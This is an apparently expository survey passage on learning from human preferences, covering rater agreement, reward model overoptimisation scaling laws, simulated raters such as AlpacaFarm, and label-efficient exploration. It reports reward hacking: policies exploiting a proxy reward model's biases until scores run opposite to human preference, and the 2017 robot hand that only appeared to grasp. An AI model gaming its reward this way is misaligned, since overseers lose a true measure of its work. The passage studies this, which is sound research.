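In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained models whose summaries the raters liked but the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing their raters closely. They recruited raters through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies and paid them by the hour. During paid training, the raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call.

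Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from certain that one summary was better to certain that the other was. The researchers published 64,832 comparisons and report that the training data took thousands of hours of rating. Even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for a clip in 2017.

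On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Using the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

These figures look much like what would be expected from people who share a standard and make independent mistakes. If each person picks the better summary 84% of the time, two people will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, 73% of the time. A majority of three will agree with a fourth person 79% of the time. But the shared standard came from the researchers, who used their own judgment to define a good summary, so high agreement doesn't show that readers in general would choose the same summaries, as was also true in the crowd study.

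Leaving out low-confidence labels or raters with poor agreement generally did not make the reward model more accurate. To check whether raters' standards drifted, the researchers included comparisons between the same two sources in most batches, and the raters' preference between them stayed roughly constant.

The reward model learned a stronger bias toward longer summaries than its raters had. When other raters improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

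### A gold model in place of people

A policy can exploit such a bias. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. Measuring this decline precisely would take many labels, because each policy needs new human comparisons.

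Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model as the rater. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained in an earlier project to predict human choices. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold model is a learned simulator, but like the simplest scripted teacher, it compares answers using a known score and makes no errors.

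They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n* sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution of answers and the original one. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

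with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first term describes the initial gain, and the second describes the damage from over-optimisation.

For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the best of 1,000 answers has a KL of 5.9 and a $d$ of 2.43. The fitted curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak were at 1,000 answers, losing the whole gain would take the best of about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement and for the same damage, so KL is not a good way to compare the two methods.

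The researchers print the answers that a small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, it picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an explanation of how potholes let water damage vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Few people would prefer the pothole answer, so although the gold model supplies a consistent target, its scores aren't a reliable measure of answers to riddles.

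Larger proxies and more labels both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. The KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues relied on did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $\beta d\log k$ higher than after a single round. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. It is consistent with results from Atari games, where agents exploited a reward model only after labelling had stopped.

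Gao and colleagues say their experiment's main limitation is that it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. As an example of the second gap, they cite the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. This error can't occur with a gold model, because the model's score defines success.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also holds for methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

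### How much do more labels buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the labels can't help a learner do better than to pick the best of those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, and this limits the gain to

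$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$$

when every answer is relevant to every prompt, and to less otherwise.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score at each number of comparisons followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the gold model sampled its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, about a third of them changed, and the $R^2$ was still about 0.95 to 0.96.

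If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule holds, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But a curve in $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, and it predicts that 150 million would be enough. The tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with error-free labels. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

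### Imitating a crowd with prompts

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated raters by prompting existing language models to choose between two answers to an instruction, rather than training a simulator on human labels. They wanted to find out cheaply which training methods work, and then apply those methods to human data.

Dubois and colleagues first simulated human raters using GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66%). But training on its labels could give qualitatively different results from training on human ones, especially in how over-optimisation appeared. Dubois and colleagues traced the problem to a lack of variability in the simulated labels. They replaced the single rater with 13, built from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random.

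Random reversals make a simulator worse at predicting any particular answer. They would lower the single GPT-4 rater's agreement with people from 65% to 57.5%. But they made the experiments more realistic, because a learner has to cope with the whole pattern of answers, including the inconsistent ones.

A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about 50 times less than human labels (45 times in the paper's introduction). Dubois and colleagues trained models by the same methods on simulated labels and on human labels. Simulated raters judged the first set of models, and human raters judged the second. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, or 0.94 without some existing models that the researchers had not trained. The result supports using the simulator to choose between methods like the ones tested, but a new method that exploits some quirk of the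 prompted models could still rank too high.

### Ten times fewer labels, according to the simulator

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned simulator to study the question from 2012 of which comparison to ask for. The simulator is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scores two answers, converts the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and uses that probability to choose between them at random. The learner is a much smaller language model, Gemma, with 9 billion parameters.

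For each prompt, the learner generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict the rater's choice for each pair, and the program sends the rater the pair on which their predictions vary most. For example, if the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the program would skip the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and send "positive" and "Neutral." Christiano and colleagues had used the same criterion with three networks in 2017 and found little benefit.

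The program updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while, but adding a small positive number to every learning signal prevented this. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the program matched a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its labels on answers from the initial model, so part of the reduction came from collecting choices on the improved model's answers as training went on. Updating continuously with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard method.

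Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They got that figure by extending two fitted curves, one of them to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in their experiments.

The researchers also used the simulator to judge the final answers, comparing them with the initial model's answers on 1,000 new prompts. The learner modelled the simulator's choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula that produced them, just as the learner of Wilson and colleagues had used its rater's formula. The researchers argue that their results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the learner and its choices are therefore complex. That complexity makes the test harder than one with a simple hidden reward, but the simulator's choices can still differ from people's. Having people compare the two methods' final answers would show whether the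 tenfold saving holds when humans judge the results.

Learned models also simulate raters in control tasks. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model compares single images, which are a smaller unit than even the shortest clip. An image can show whether a drawer is open, but not whether a walking robot is about to fall.

### Preferring an answer and giving it

A language model that gives answers people like may seem a natural stand-in for a person. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show why that doesn't follow. Let $p_H(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If a model starts from exactly this distribution and then learns from preferences with a KL penalty, the best policy is

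$$p_P(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_H(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward that describes people's preferences. Suppose people write a terse answer half the time and a thorough one half the time, and the reward of the thorough one is higher by $\beta$. The trained model will write the thorough answer 73% of the time. The two distributions are identical only if people like all the answers equally.

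To test this, the researchers trained two models on answers that users of Reddit and StackExchange had written and voted on. They weighted all answers to a question equally in one condition, and gave popular answers more or less weight in the others. The models predicted new human answers less well with either unequal weighting than with equal weighting. The same happened in all 40 trials in which the researchers shuffled the weights at random. The predictions therefore got worse because some answers counted for more than others, regardless of which answers those were.

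The study concerns the answers people write, not their judgments as raters, so it doesn't show that a chat model judges badly. But the same distinction applies to judgments. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$. A simulator that always picks $A$ agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, whereas two raters agree with each other only 58% of the time. A simulator that picks $A$ 70% of the time reproduces the raters' split, but it also agrees with a rater only 58% of the time. High agreement can therefore mean that a simulator has too little variety, which was the problem with AlpacaFarm's single prompt.

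A better check is to compare the simulator's full distribution of choices with that of several people who judged the same pairs, and then test whether training on either leads to the same conclusions. The second step matters most when researchers use the simulator to choose between algorithms. Yuan, Lin and colleagues also found that a model prompted to play an ordinary forum user recovered less of the variation between people than one trained directly on human answers. If the same holds for judgments, a simulator fitted to raters' choices should represent them more accurately than a prompted one, provided it predicts choices it was not trained on.

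### From one answer to a run of actions

Language models now also act as agents that take many actions in a row, such as editing files and running programs. A single label on such a run covers every action and all the text in each one. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to get worse with long-running agents.

Suppose a task takes 50 actions, each is right 95% of the time, and one wrong action ruins the result. Only 8% of runs succeed, and in 85% of pairs both runs fail. A rater who looks only at the outcome would have to call these pairs ties. Ren and Xie proved that labels on whole runs can be extremely inefficient for this kind of task. If the rater compares only the first ten actions of each run, exactly one run is free of errors up to that point in 48% of pairs, but the rater has to recognise a wrong action from those ten actions alone.

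Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work, but suggest learning a value model alongside the reward model, an idea from Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). The value model predicts the rewards still to come, so a learner could interpret a preference for an unfinished run as partly a judgment of its prospects, much as Knox and colleagues' regret model does for clips.

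If an agent works in software that can return to an earlier state, researchers could also revive Cheng and colleagues' 2011 approach of comparing two actions by the runs that follow each. Unless success can be tested automatically, a person would have to judge every finished run, so five runs after each action would mean reading ten complete runs to label a single step. The method also can't be used for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.
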